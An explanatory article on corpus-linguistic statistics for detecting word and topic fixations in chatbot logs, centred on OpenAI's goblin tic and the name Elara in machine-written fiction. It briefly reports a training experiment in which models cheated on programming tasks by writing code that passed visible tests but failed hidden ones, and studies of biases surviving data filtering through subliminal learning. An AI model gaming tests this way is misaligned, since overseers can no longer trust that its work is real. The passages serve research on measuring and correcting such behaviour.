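# Statistical methods for detecting topical fixations in model conversation logs

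## What a fixation is and how two bodies of text are compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes develop fixations. A fixation is a word, name or subject that a model brings up more often than its prompts and the kind of text explain. People who use a chatbot every day may come to suspect one, but confirming it requires a count, something to compare the count with, and a record of who wrote each part of the conversation. Most of the tools predate chatbots by decades and come from corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text.

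Two company reports from April 2026 describe suspicions of this sort. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic noted that the model had brought up the British cultural theorist Mark Fisher in several unrelated conversations about philosophy, and that the philosopher Thomas Nagel also recurred. OpenAI supported its account with counts, but Anthropic gave none for the philosophers, so readers can't tell whether "several" means four conversations in ten or four in ten thousand.

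### Fixations, tics, styles and topics

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, define a verbal tic as a recurring expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". An offer of further help at the end of every reply, whatever the question, would qualify. The paper critically reviews studies, company documents and user complaints up to 1 October 2026. It includes no new model output, so it is useful here for its definitions and measurement rules.

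A verbal tic is a fixation on wording. A fixation on a subject can occur without repeated wording. For example, a model might keep returning to loneliness in different words, and a search for one phrase would miss it. The goblins fall somewhere between the two, since the word recurs in replies about other things. A writing style is broader than either kind of fixation. It consists of many small habits, such as sentence length or frequent use of "however", none of which needs to stand out alone. A topic the user chose is not a fixation, no matter how often the model mentions it.

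Frequency alone is therefore weak evidence of a fixation. Wu and colleagues point out that technical terms often need repeating and that reassurance may suit a personal disclosure, so they ask for a comparison with language that serves similar purposes and audiences. They also propose a second measure, in which human readers judge, for each reply containing the pattern, whether any use of it was unnecessary or inappropriate. This measure is closer to what irritates people, but it depends on the readers' taste, so Wu and colleagues want analysts to publish how far the readers agreed.

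### What a log contains

A log is a stored record of conversations. A usable log separates the system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, which the user usually doesn't see), the user's turns and the model's turns. Some logs also contain tool messages, such as search results, and reasoning traces, the working text that some models write before an answer. Wu and colleagues advise analysts to treat traces and final answers separately, because an opening phrase that recurs in one may never appear in the other.

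Real conversation logs can be difficult to process. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbot use. They excluded some of the logs they received because the files, such as images, were difficult to parse. Readable files also need care because ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree. When a user regenerates a reply, the export keeps both versions, so an analyst who counts every branch may count the same prompt more than once. The export also includes system and tool messages that the user did not see but that can influence the reply.

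In *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations that people had shared by public link, only the ChatGPT and Grok records give a time for each turn, and the ChatGPT records also give the model version. Both details matter because a provider can replace the model behind a service without renaming the service. Wu and colleagues report that Xiaomi did this with MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 25 September 2026. If a new favourite word appeared that week, an analyst without dates could not connect it with the replacement.

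A study of a model's habits should count only the words the model wrote. If a system prompt contains "playful" twice and appears at the start of 10,000 conversations, counting the full conversations adds 20,000 occurrences that aren't in the model's replies. User turns distort the counts in the same way on a smaller scale. For example, a novelist who pastes in many chapters will fill the log with the characters' names.

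The labels on the turns do not fully solve this, because they show who sent a text, not who wrote it. One participant in the study by Moore and colleagues asked a chatbot for a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many conversations and kept revising it, so the model's words came back as user text. Copying also happens in the other direction, since a reply that corrects, translates or summarises a document will carry the document's vocabulary. One remedy is to search each reply for long runs of words that appeared earlier in the conversation and exclude them from the count.

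The analyst should keep the user turns and system prompts in a separate file to check who used the word first. This check is better than any statistic for determining whether the model used the word out of habit or because the user or system prompt had introduced it.

### Explanations to rule out first

Even with quotations removed, a word may recur in the model's own turns because of the subjects users raise. For example, a model will mention bats often if many users ask about them. Some analysts deal with this by choosing words that depend less on subject. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) tracked 97 verbs through student reports, because nouns and adjectives varied more with the report's topic. This works well for habits of wording, but not for a fixation on a subject such as Mark Fisher, which consists largely of the nouns and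 names that the filter would remove. To detect that kind of fixation, the analyst has to compare replies to the same or similar prompts.

Genre has a similar effect. *Keyword Analysis* (Cvrček, 2026) gives the example of a romance novel, which uses "love" and "heart" more than general language does. A model that writes romances on request will also use these words more, so the fair comparison is with other romances.

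Length is easier to overlook. If a word turns up at random once in every 10,000 words, about 2% of 200-word replies and about 18% of 2,000-word replies will contain it, even though the model uses it at the same rate in both. Dividing the word's count by the total number of words corrects the rate for length, but it doesn't correct the share of replies that contain the word. In a long conversation, one mention can also lead to another, because the model reads its earlier turns before it writes the next one. Ten mentions in one conversation are therefore much weaker evidence of a fixation than ten mentions spread across ten conversations.

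A handful of unusual conversations can produce the whole effect. One prolific user who asks for a long serial about the same heroine can put her name into thousands of replies, and in the totals it will look like a fixation of the model. Corpus linguists already knew about this problem. Rayson and Potts, in *Analysing keyword lists*, discuss a 2006 study of 12,757 posts to online cancer support groups. The researchers had not linked posts to the people who wrote them, so they could not rule out that a few talkative members had supplied words that looked typical of the group.

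The system prompt can cause a fixation even when its text is excluded from the count, because the model follows its instructions. The natural test is to send the same requests with and without the system prompt, but a difference between the results may not fully explain the fixation. For example, OpenAI found that goblin mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. The published system prompt for that personality contains instructions to be playful but doesn't mention goblins, so it can explain the tone but leaves the choice of creature unexplained.

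### Counting and comparing

A corpus is a collection of texts assembled for study. The target corpus is the one being examined, here usually one model's replies. The analyst compares it with a baseline, which corpus linguists call the reference corpus. CASS's *Corpus linguistics* (2013), a glossary from a research centre at Lancaster University, describes a reference corpus as one that represents a language in general, and calls two corpora comparable if their texts were chosen by similar or identical rules. For detecting fixations, it matters more that the baseline is comparable to the target than that it represents the language in general.

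Each occurrence of a word is a token and each distinct word is a type. "The cat saw the dog" has five tokens and four types, if the software ignores capitals. Ignoring capitals can change the results. Rayson and Potts note that most programs convert all text to upper or lower case, which merges "Polish" with "polish", and that "todo", "to-do" and "to do" need matching by hand or by rule. In a model's logs, converting case would merge the theorist's name "Fisher" with the noun "fisher".

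Corpora differ in size, so analysts compare rates, usually given as occurrences per million words. The counts below are invented and show how often the word "lighthouse" appears in one model's replies and in other models' replies to the same kinds of prompt.

| | Target | Baseline |
|---|---:|---:|
| Occurrences of "lighthouse" | 90 | 50 |
| All other words | 1,999,910 | 4,999,950 |
| All words | 2,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
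| Rate per million words | 45 | 10 |
| Replies in the corpus | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Replies that contain the word | 12 (0.30%) | 45 (0.45%) |

Keyness is the degree to which an item is more frequent in the target than in the baseline. Software builds the top part of this table for every word in the two corpora, scores each word and sorts the list, so that words unusually common in the target are at one end and words unusually rare in it are at the other. Cvrček calls for two kinds of number. A significance test, often the log-likelihood statistic (G2), measures the evidence that the two rates differ at all. An effect size, such as the ratio of the rates (4.5 in the table), measures how large the difference is. Using both is especially important for chatbot logs, which can be so large that a trivial difference passes the significance test.

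The last row makes it doubtful that the model has a fixation on lighthouses, although the rates alone suggest one. All 90 occurrences come from 12 replies, and the word's prevalence, the share of replies that contain it, is lower in the target than in the baseline. Replies in both corpora average 500 words, so length cannot explain this. Perhaps a few users asked for stories set on a rocky coast. Dispersion is how evenly an item's occurrences are spread over the texts of a corpus, and as Cvrček points out, a relative frequency cannot account for it.

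To measure dispersion, an analyst must first decide what counts as one text, such as a reply, a conversation or a user's whole history. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a study of ChatGPT and Gemini histories from 2,626 people, split longer sessions wherever the vocabulary of consecutive prompts suggested a new topic, because one session may cover several unrelated topics. This produced about 395,000 units. Small units help an analyst see whether a name appears across different topics, but they also make one person's habit look widespread if the analyst forgets that many units come from the same user.

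Stylometry measures style, mostly from very common words such as "the", "of" and "but", to compare or identify authors. Writers need those words whatever the topic, so their rates depend less on topic than the rates of nouns do. Unlike keyness, which picks out the single items that set a target apart, stylometry combines many small differences into one profile. Two models can be easy to tell apart by such a profile even if neither has a fixation.

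None of these scores shows why a word appears. Cvrček treats a keyword list as the start of interpretation, and the next step is a concordance, a display of every occurrence with the words around it. Reading even fifty of these lines will often show whether the model raised a subject unprompted, as long as the reader can also see the user's preceding turn.

The method grew out of dissatisfaction with choosing keywords by intuition. *Querying keywords* recounts how writers such as J. R. Firth in 1957 and Raymond Williams in 1983 picked words that they believed carried important social ideas. Knut Hofland and Stig Johansson used statistics instead in 1982 to compare a million words of American English with a million words of British English. Mike Scott then made it routine to compare whole word lists with WordSmith Tools, a program for personal computers released in 1996. In *Developing WordSmith*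 (2008), Scott recalls writing an early word-listing program for a student from Malaysia who wanted to analyse the vocabulary of her textbooks.

### Where in training a habit can arise

A developer trains an assistant in stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The result is a base model, which continues a text but has little of an assistant's manner. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations supplied by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. The scores may come from a fixed rule or from a second model that has learned which replies people prefer. These later stages produce a tuned model. A fixation can enter through the original text, the examples or the scores, and can pass from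 one stage to another. OpenAI describes a loop in which replies from reinforcement learning become examples for later fine-tuning and carry a favoured word with them. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can help show where a fixation entered. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which presents collections of model-written English and Czech, includes both kinds of model. The phrase "testament to" is rare or absent in the base models' English and common in the tuned models'. This suggests that the fixation came from the later stages, but not whether the examples or the scores were responsible. Determining that requires the training data and replies from successive points in training, which outsiders can rarely access.

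## Goblins in ChatGPT: measuring how much a word is overused

OpenAI traced ChatGPT's overuse of "goblin" to a training reward for one optional personality. It could do so because it had ChatGPT's logs, the scores its models' answers received, and the examples the models had learned from. The figures it published illustrate how analysts measure the overuse of a word, and what remains unknown when a company gives percentages without counts.

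### The count after GPT-5.1

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began checking the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

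Both figures are effect sizes. Gabrielatos and Marchi (2011), in *Keyness*, proposed the percentage difference as the right measure for ranking keywords. To calculate it, the analyst subtracts the baseline rate from the target rate, divides by the baseline rate and multiplies by 100. The ratio of the two rates carries the same information. For example, a word whose rate has risen by 175% is 2.75 times as frequent as before, not 1.75 times. A third form is the log ratio, which is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio. Each extra point represents a doubling of the ratio, as CASS's *Log Ratio* explains.

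| | Percentage difference | Ratio of rates | Log ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "goblin" | +175% | 2.75 | 1.46 |
| "gremlin" | +52% | 1.52 | 0.60 |

The log ratio is symmetric for increases and decreases. If a word's frequency doubles, it scores +1, and if it halves, it scores −1, whereas the percentage changes are +100% and −50%. A score near zero means the word is about equally frequent in both corpora.

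These numbers don't depend on how much text the analyst counted, so testing whether the difference might be chance requires the counts themselves. OpenAI did not publish any counts, so the ones below are invented to match a 175% rise.

| | After the launch (target) | Before the launch (baseline) | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "goblin" | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| All other words | 9,999,890 | 9,999,960 | 19,999,850 |
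| All words | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 20,000,000 |

The log-likelihood statistic, G2, compares these observed counts with the counts to expect if the launch had changed nothing. Anthony (2023), in *Common statistics used in corpus linguistics*, sets out the calculation. The expected count for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the total number of words. The two corpora here are the same size, so the 150 goblins should split evenly, 75 to each. With O for an observed count and E for an expected one, the formula is:

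G2 = 2 × the sum, over all four cells, of O × ln(O / E)

The "goblin" cells contribute 110 × ln(110/75) = 42.13 and 40 × ln(40/75) = −25.14. Their sum is 16.99, and doubling it gives a G2 of 34.0. The two cells for all other words add less than 0.001 in total, so many programs use a shorter formula that omits them.

Analysts compare G2 with a cut-off, which a Lancaster University course page gives as 3.84 for the 5% level and 6.63 for the 1% level. If the true rates were equal, fewer than one in a hundred comparisons would produce a G2 above 6.63. The G2 for the invented goblin counts is well above both cut-offs, but only because the example has 20 million words. The next table keeps the rates fixed and changes the amount of text.

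| Words in each corpus | "goblin" after | "goblin" before | Ratio of rates | G2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 11 | 4 | 2.75 | 3.4 |
| 3 million | 33 | 12 | 2.75 | 10.2 |
| 10 million | 110 | 40 | 2.75 | 34.0 |
| 100 million | 1,100 | 400 | 2.75 | 339.7 |

A hundred times as much text gives a hundred times the G2, even though the model uses the word at the same rate in every row. A large G2 can therefore come from a trivial difference. For example, if "however" occurs 500,000 times in a billion words before the launch and 510,000 times in a billion words after it, the rise is 2%, which no reader would notice. Its G2 is about 99, nearly three times the G2 for goblins in the 10-million-word row.

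In real corpora, words with similar G2 scores can also differ greatly in how much their frequency changed. Gabrielatos and Marchi compared British broadsheet newspapers from 1993 (96 million words) with those from 2005 (156 million words). "Serb" and "British" had similar G2 scores, 6,966 and 6,732, but "Serb" was about 1,500% more frequent in the earlier papers and "British" only 47% more. "The" had the second-highest G2, 32,366, though its frequency differed by only 9.7%. The top hundred keywords by G2 and the top hundred by percentage difference had only three words in common.

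G2 also assumes that each word is drawn independently, but mentions of goblins in chat logs tend to cluster within a conversation. In *Measuring Keyness*, Evert recommends counting the documents that contain a word, where that suits the material, and cites two studies that found such counts more robust. This handles the simplest form of the problem, and measures of dispersion handle more of it.

Without counts, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a G2 for "goblin" or a margin of error for the 175% rise. Chance is an unlikely explanation given how many replies ChatGPT writes, so the missing absolute rate is a more serious problem. A 175% rise could take a word from 4 to 11 occurrences per million words. If replies averaged 500 words, that would be a change from one goblin in every 500 replies to one in about every 180, and most users would never notice. It could also take a word from 400 to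 1,100 occurrences per million, which would average more than one goblin for every two replies.

The period before the launch may not have been a clean baseline either. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started earlier. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, reports that "gremlin" first appeared in its author's chats on 23 November 2024, with the older model GPT-4o, and became frequent in March and April 2025. One person's chats can't establish a rate, but they suggest that the 175% rise may have come on top of an existing habit. If OpenAI's baseline included late October, requests for Halloween stories would also have raised the earlier count and made the rise look smaller than it was.

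### Checking one word and searching for any word

OpenAI counted "goblin" because an employee had noticed it, and the way a word is chosen affects how strong the evidence has to be. If an analyst tests a single word chosen in advance, the ordinary significance cut-offs apply, and 33 uses of "goblin" against 12, with a G2 of 10.2, would be convincing. But an analyst who runs the same test on every word in the logs will find many such differences by chance.

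If the two corpora share a vocabulary of 50,000 words and the model has not changed, about 500 words will still appear significant at the 1% level. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 50,000 words, a level of 5% becomes one in a million, and the cut-off for G2 rises from 3.84 to about 23.9. The 33 goblins are then no longer significant, but the 110 in the larger sample still are.

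Most real checks test more than one word but less than the whole vocabulary. The researcher's two words joined a list of suspected tics, but OpenAI did not publish the list or its length. A list of ten words would need a cut-off of about 7.9, which makes the test only a little stricter. A full search needs a higher cut-off, but it can find words that nobody had in mind. People notice goblins because they are funny. An assistant might overuse "quietly" for months before anyone complained, and a check limited to words from complaints would not include it.

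Someone who searches the whole vocabulary must also decide how to sort the results. Evert points out that sorting by G2 puts very common words at the top, while sorting by ratio puts very rare ones first. A word that occurs three times in the target and once in the baseline has a higher ratio than "goblin" in the table above, even though so few occurrences are almost no evidence. One common solution is to discard every word that fails the corrected test and rank the rest by ratio. Another is to rank words by log-odds with a prior, a keyness score that pulls the estimates for rare words towards a background frequency.

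Evert's own solution is to rank words by a cautious estimate of the ratio. The analyst calculates a confidence interval for each ratio, widened to allow for the number of words tested, and takes the end of the interval nearest to 1. If the interval includes 1, the word scores zero. In a search of 50,000 words, the invented goblins would score zero in the 3-million-word row. With 10 million words the cautious ratio would be about 1.15, and with 100 million about 2.1. It approaches the true figure of 2.75 as the evidence accumulates, so a single number takes account of both the size of the difference and the amount of text behind it. (Evert reports the logarithm of this ratio.)

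R Documentation's *keyness* describes free software for this calculation. By default, the software corrects for as many tests as there are words in its input. If an analyst picks out the hundred most suspicious words by eye and enters only those, the software will correct for a hundred tests, even though the search covered the whole vocabulary.

A related error is to test a word on the same text in which the analyst found it. The analyst may have noticed the word only because it happened to be frequent in that text, and the test then counts the same chance excess as evidence. Wu and colleagues advise analysts to find candidate patterns in one sample and test them in another. This is easy with chat logs, because an analyst can list candidates from one week's conversations and count only those in the next week's. The problem was small for the researcher's goblins, since a few remembered replies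 would hardly change a count across all of ChatGPT.

### The Nerdy personality

OpenAI and its users noticed a larger rise with GPT-5.4. A second analysis compared the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT's settings. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

These two shares are enough to calculate a ratio. Let N be the number of responses and M the number of mentions. Nerdy responses contained 0.667M mentions in 0.025N responses, and all the others contained 0.333M mentions in 0.975N responses. Dividing one rate by the other gives:

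(0.667M / 0.025N) ÷ (0.333M / 0.975N) ≈ 78

Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as responses in other styles, which is a log ratio of about 6.3. M and N cancel out, so the calculation neither needs nor gives the absolute rates. Dividing 66.7 by 2.5 gives a lower figure, about 27, because it compares Nerdy responses with the average for all responses, including Nerdy ones.

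The ratio of 78 is calculated per response, not per word. If Nerdy responses were twice as long as the rest, the ratio per word would be 39. Users also chose the Nerdy personality themselves, and those who did may ask about fantasy games more often than others. Either factor could explain part of the gap, but the set of conversations would have to be very lopsided to explain all of it. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had merely picked up an internet trend, mentions of goblins would have been spread more evenly across ChatGPT.

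A third of all goblin mentions appeared outside Nerdy. Replacing Nerdy's responses with ordinary ones should reduce mentions to 0.333/0.975, or about 34%, of their earlier level. OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026 and attributes a drop in creature words from GPT-5.4 Thinking to that decision.

### The reward, and how the habit spread

The Nerdy prompt could not explain the choice of creature, so OpenAI looked for the source in training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare the scores of answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning. For each task, it compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers that did not. Comparing answers to the same task is a good design because a difference in subject can't explain a difference in score. The reward that OpenAI had built to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets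 in the audit, it tended to score the answers with creature words higher.

That percentage is the share of datasets in which creature words scored higher, and it doesn't show how much higher. It is also hard to judge because OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets. The smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 2.7% of the time. If the split were 160 out of 210, it would almost never happen by chance.

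Even a very consistent difference doesn't show whether the reward favoured the creature words themselves or playful writing, in which goblins happen to be common. An analyst with access to the reward could find out by replacing only the word "goblin" in existing answers with a plain word such as "problem" and scoring them again. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given especially high rewards to metaphors with creatures, which fits either explanation.

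The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked mentions during training in both conditions and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. With invented numbers, if mentions under the Nerdy prompt went from 100 to 400 per million words, mentions without it might have gone from 2 to 8. Both rates would have quadrupled, despite absolute increases of 300 and 6. OpenAI took the similar rise as evidence that training for one personality had changed the model's behaviour in general. Some other part of the training that favoured goblins in both conditions could also have caused it. A run without the Nerdy reward would have shown which explanation was right, but OpenAI does not report one.

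Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite the goblins in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* as a motive for a controlled experiment on much smaller models. They produced answers to varied user requests, with the word "Goblin" in every answer, and trained separate copies of a model on these answers, each under one of 15 system prompts. They then measured how often each copy mentioned goblins under the other prompts. Copies trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under many other prompts, while some copies trained under more unusual prompts mostly did so only under the prompt used in their training.

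To explain the difference, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state before training. The further a prompt moved it, the more closely the new behaviour stayed tied to that prompt. The correlation, averaged over goblins and three other behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. If this explanation is right, a habit learned under a Nerdy personality close to ChatGPT's ordinary manner would probably spread beyond that personality. The experiment trained models to imitate examples instead of using rewards, and every example contained a goblin, so it makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible but doesn't test it directly.

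The habit could also spread through the loop between reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did.

### Why "frog" needed reading

The search of the training data also turned up words that were not on the original list. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics. Frogs also came up, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

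A raw count of "frog" includes both answers about amphibians and advice on tax returns in which the model mentioned frogs unprompted. Suppose a search finds 1,000 replies with "frog" and 1,000 with "goblin", and someone reads a random 100 of each along with the user's preceding turn. In 94 of the frog replies, the user had asked about frogs or about something that called for one. In only 12 of the goblin replies had the user asked about folklore or a game. The estimated number of unprompted mentions is then 60 for "frog" and 880 for "goblin". With a sample of 100, the estimate for "frog" is rough, somewhere between 20 and 130, but it is precise enough to keep "frog" off the list of overused words.

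Other creature words are harder to sort. "Troll" is the ordinary word for someone who provokes people online. "Gremlin" is old engineering slang for an unexplained fault, so a model that writes about "gremlins in the wiring" may be using a stock phrase correctly. A reader who counts every such use as legitimate will find a smaller fixation than one who counts none. Researchers therefore need to write down a rule for doubtful cases before they start reading, and apply the same rule to the baseline.

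### The fixes

After withdrawing the Nerdy personality, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered training data that contained creature words. However, GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees who tried the model in Codex noticed its goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that bans goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Willison (2026) published the wording in a blog post on 28 April, the day before OpenAI's report.

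An instruction like this makes the logs harder to interpret. If goblins become rare in Codex, the count shows that the model follows the instruction, but the underlying tendency may be as strong as ever. OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the goblin lines, so anyone can compare its output on the same tasks with and without them.

### What outsiders measured

The most useful outside evidence came from Arena, a site where people compare the answers of different models. Arena published a plot of how often successive GPT models had used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words in its own traffic, and said it confirmed the phenomenon. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes Arena's comment that it had no anti-gremlin instruction on its side and could watch GPT-5.5 "run free". The plot is useful because the data did not come from OpenAI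 and because Arena shows many models to the same kind of visitor. However, different models answered different prompts, so the plot can't separate a change in the models from a change in what visitors asked.

The LessWrong post also reports some quick tests that could not reproduce the habit. They covered five models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, with ten runs per model for each prompt, both without a system prompt and with the Codex system prompt. The results below are from the runs without a system prompt.

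| Request | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Name a creature that starts with G: answered "goblin" | 0/10 | 0/10 | 5/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n": answered "goblin" | 0/10 | 0/10 | 8/10 | 3/10 | 0/10 |
| What to discuss about fantasy and adventure: mentioned goblins | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |

The author took this as evidence that the goblins were not a by-product of training on human feedback, and leaned towards explaining them as a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. OpenAI's report then traced them to a reward in training. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in the post, had come closer by suggesting that a few raters liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their approval, although the reward was actually for a personality.

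The tests were too small to find a rare habit. Ten replies without a goblin are compatible with any true rate up to about 26%. If a model mentions goblins in one reply out of 200, ten replies will contain none 95% of the time, and it would take about 600 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Companies can detect such habits because they have millions of replies. A user who sees one goblin in a month of conversations may have noticed a real habit but can't prove it from so few replies.

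The prompts were also the wrong kind for detecting the fixation. OpenAI reported that the creatures appeared in metaphors, in answers about other subjects, and in a personality that the tests did not include. Asking for a creature beginning with G measures which one the model names when it has to choose. A better test would ask for help with ordinary tasks, such as fixing a program or planning a week, and count the unprompted mentions of goblins.

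Another test in the post bears on whether a model that keeps mentioning goblins likes them. Each model had to call goblins "Good" or "Bad" in one word. GPT-5.5 answered "Bad" in all ten runs without a system prompt and "Good" in all ten with the Codex prompt, which discourages talk of goblins. GPT-5.2, which named goblins most readily in the other tests, also answered "Bad" in all ten runs without a system prompt. Ten runs are enough to show a reversal as complete as GPT-5.5's. An answer that changes with the system prompt is poor evidence of a settled preference. OpenAI's explanation doesn't require such a preference, because a reward can make a word more frequent whatever opinion the model gives when asked.

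### Does deleting the word delete the habit?

Filtering removes the examples in which the habit is visible, but the remaining examples, written by the same goblin-prone model, might still pass it on. Experiments from 2025 on subliminal learning gave reason for concern. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. A system prompt tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and the model then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The experimenters discard every output that contains anything except numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the rest without the system prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training, although its training data contained no words.

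Deleting every reply that contains "goblin" might leave some of the habit behind if a preference can pass through lists of numbers, but Nief and colleagues found that this kind of transfer is fragile. It appeared when they trained the student with LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was weak or absent if the add-on was too small or too large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one series with wolves, the model named them in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues worked mainly with two small open models, and they note that OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Their results make it less likely, but still possible, that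 the goblin habit would persist after filtering because of this kind of transfer.

Phantom transfer, in which the teacher writes ordinary answers instead of number lists, is a closer parallel to filtered chat data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes how experimenters remove the answers that refer to the favoured subject, first with fixed rules and then with a second model as judge, and how the student can still pick up the bias. However, the biases in these experiments are usually preferences given to the teacher by a system prompt, and a habit of using goblins in metaphors may behave differently.

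A model that has learned to compare every software bug to a small mischievous creature may switch to "imp" after "goblin" is filtered out. Wu and colleagues warn that banning words can change the wording of a model's replies without changing its judgments, and a habit of metaphor could survive in the same way. The count of "goblin" would then fall to zero, and the filter would appear to have worked. Deleting every example with a creature word also removes sensible answers about folklore and wildlife.

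Removing the reward addresses the cause, since a model still rewarded for mentioning goblins would learn to do so again even from clean data. Zhao and colleagues instead tested a training penalty that discourages changes to the model's default behaviour while it learns something under a special prompt. In their reinforcement learning experiment, the unwanted behaviour was cheating on programming tasks by writing code that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. The penalty cut the cheating rate from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

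OpenAI's report contains no counts from a model trained after the filtering, so it can't show how well the fix worked. A fair test would give the old and new models the same everyday requests, with and without a playful system prompt, and leave out the ban on creatures throughout. It would count the six banned creatures and others that the ban doesn't name, such as imps and gnomes. Comparing all the words the two models used, with the stricter cut-off, could then reveal a replacement that nobody had listed.

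## The name Elara in machine-written fiction: rare words and inflated ratios

"Goblin" is an ordinary English word, so the ratio between two of its rates is fairly stable. Ratios become unreliable for words that people hardly ever write, such as Elara, a woman's name that language models often give to characters in fiction.

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) measured the name's overuse as part of a project to find and remove repetitive wording. They had each model write 2,000 pieces in response to creative-writing prompts from Reddit, and divided the frequency of each word or phrase in the output by its frequency in human text. The table shows the results they highlight for gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google.

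| Word or phrase | Ratio to human text |
|---|---:|
| Elara | 85,513 |
| unsettlingly | 3,833 |
| shimmered | 2,882 |
| stammered | 2,043 |
| heart hammered ribs | 1,192 |
| voice trembling slightly | 731 |
| said voice devoid | 693 |
| felt profound sense | 550 |

The phrases look incomplete because the software removed very common words, such as "against" and "her", before counting three-word sequences, so "heart hammered ribs" covers "her heart hammered against her ribs" and its variants. Paech and colleagues required each item to occur in responses to at least three prompts so that the name of a single story's heroine would not appear on their lists of overused items.

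### Where the human frequencies came from

For single words, Paech and colleagues used wordfreq, a software library that estimates word frequency. Speer's documentation for *wordfreq* lists seven kinds of English source: Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. For phrases, Paech and colleagues built their own baseline from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright works from Project Gutenberg.

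The word baseline is therefore general English, while the phrase baseline is much closer to fiction. Almost any novel would have a high ratio for "stammered" against wordfreq, because news reports and encyclopedias rarely use the word. Some of Elara's ratio likewise comes from stories having named characters. Because the baselines differ, the table doesn't show that Gemma overuses the name 72 times as much as the hammering-heart phrase.

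### Why the ratio explodes

A small baseline count causes a separate problem, even when the baseline is the right kind of text. Suppose a model writes the name "Ysolde" 400 times in 2 million words, or 200 times per million, and the human baseline contains 100 million words.

| "Ysolde" in the baseline | Baseline rate per million | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 1 | 0.01 | 20,000 |
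| 5 | 0.05 | 4,000 |

The model's use of the name is the same in every row, and chance alone could produce any of the three baseline counts. If people really use the name twice per 100 million words, a baseline of this size will contain no occurrences about 14% of the time, one occurrence 27% of the time, and five or more 5% of the time. Names also tend to cluster. If the baseline happened to include one novel that mentions a Ysolde 300 times, the ratio would fall to about 67.

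Wordfreq's English list includes only words that occur at least once per 100 million words, so its smallest nonzero frequency is about 0.01 per million. By default, the software returns zero for any other word, and Speer suggests that users may want to set a minimum to avoid this sudden drop. If the baseline rate for Elara was 0.01 per million, a ratio of 85,513 means that Gemma wrote the name about 855 times per million words. A baseline rate of 0.02 per million would have halved the ratio for the same stories.

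*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) reports enough counts to show how much the ratio depends on the choice of denominator. Hamilton and Mimno asked four models for 20,000 stories with minimal prompts such as "Write a story", and Elara appeared 1,221 times per million words in the results. The ratios below divide that rate by the rates they report for other texts.

| Comparison text | "Elara" per million words | Ratio |
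|---|---:|---:|
| 2,700 contemporary novels | 0.0 (rounded) | over 24,000 |
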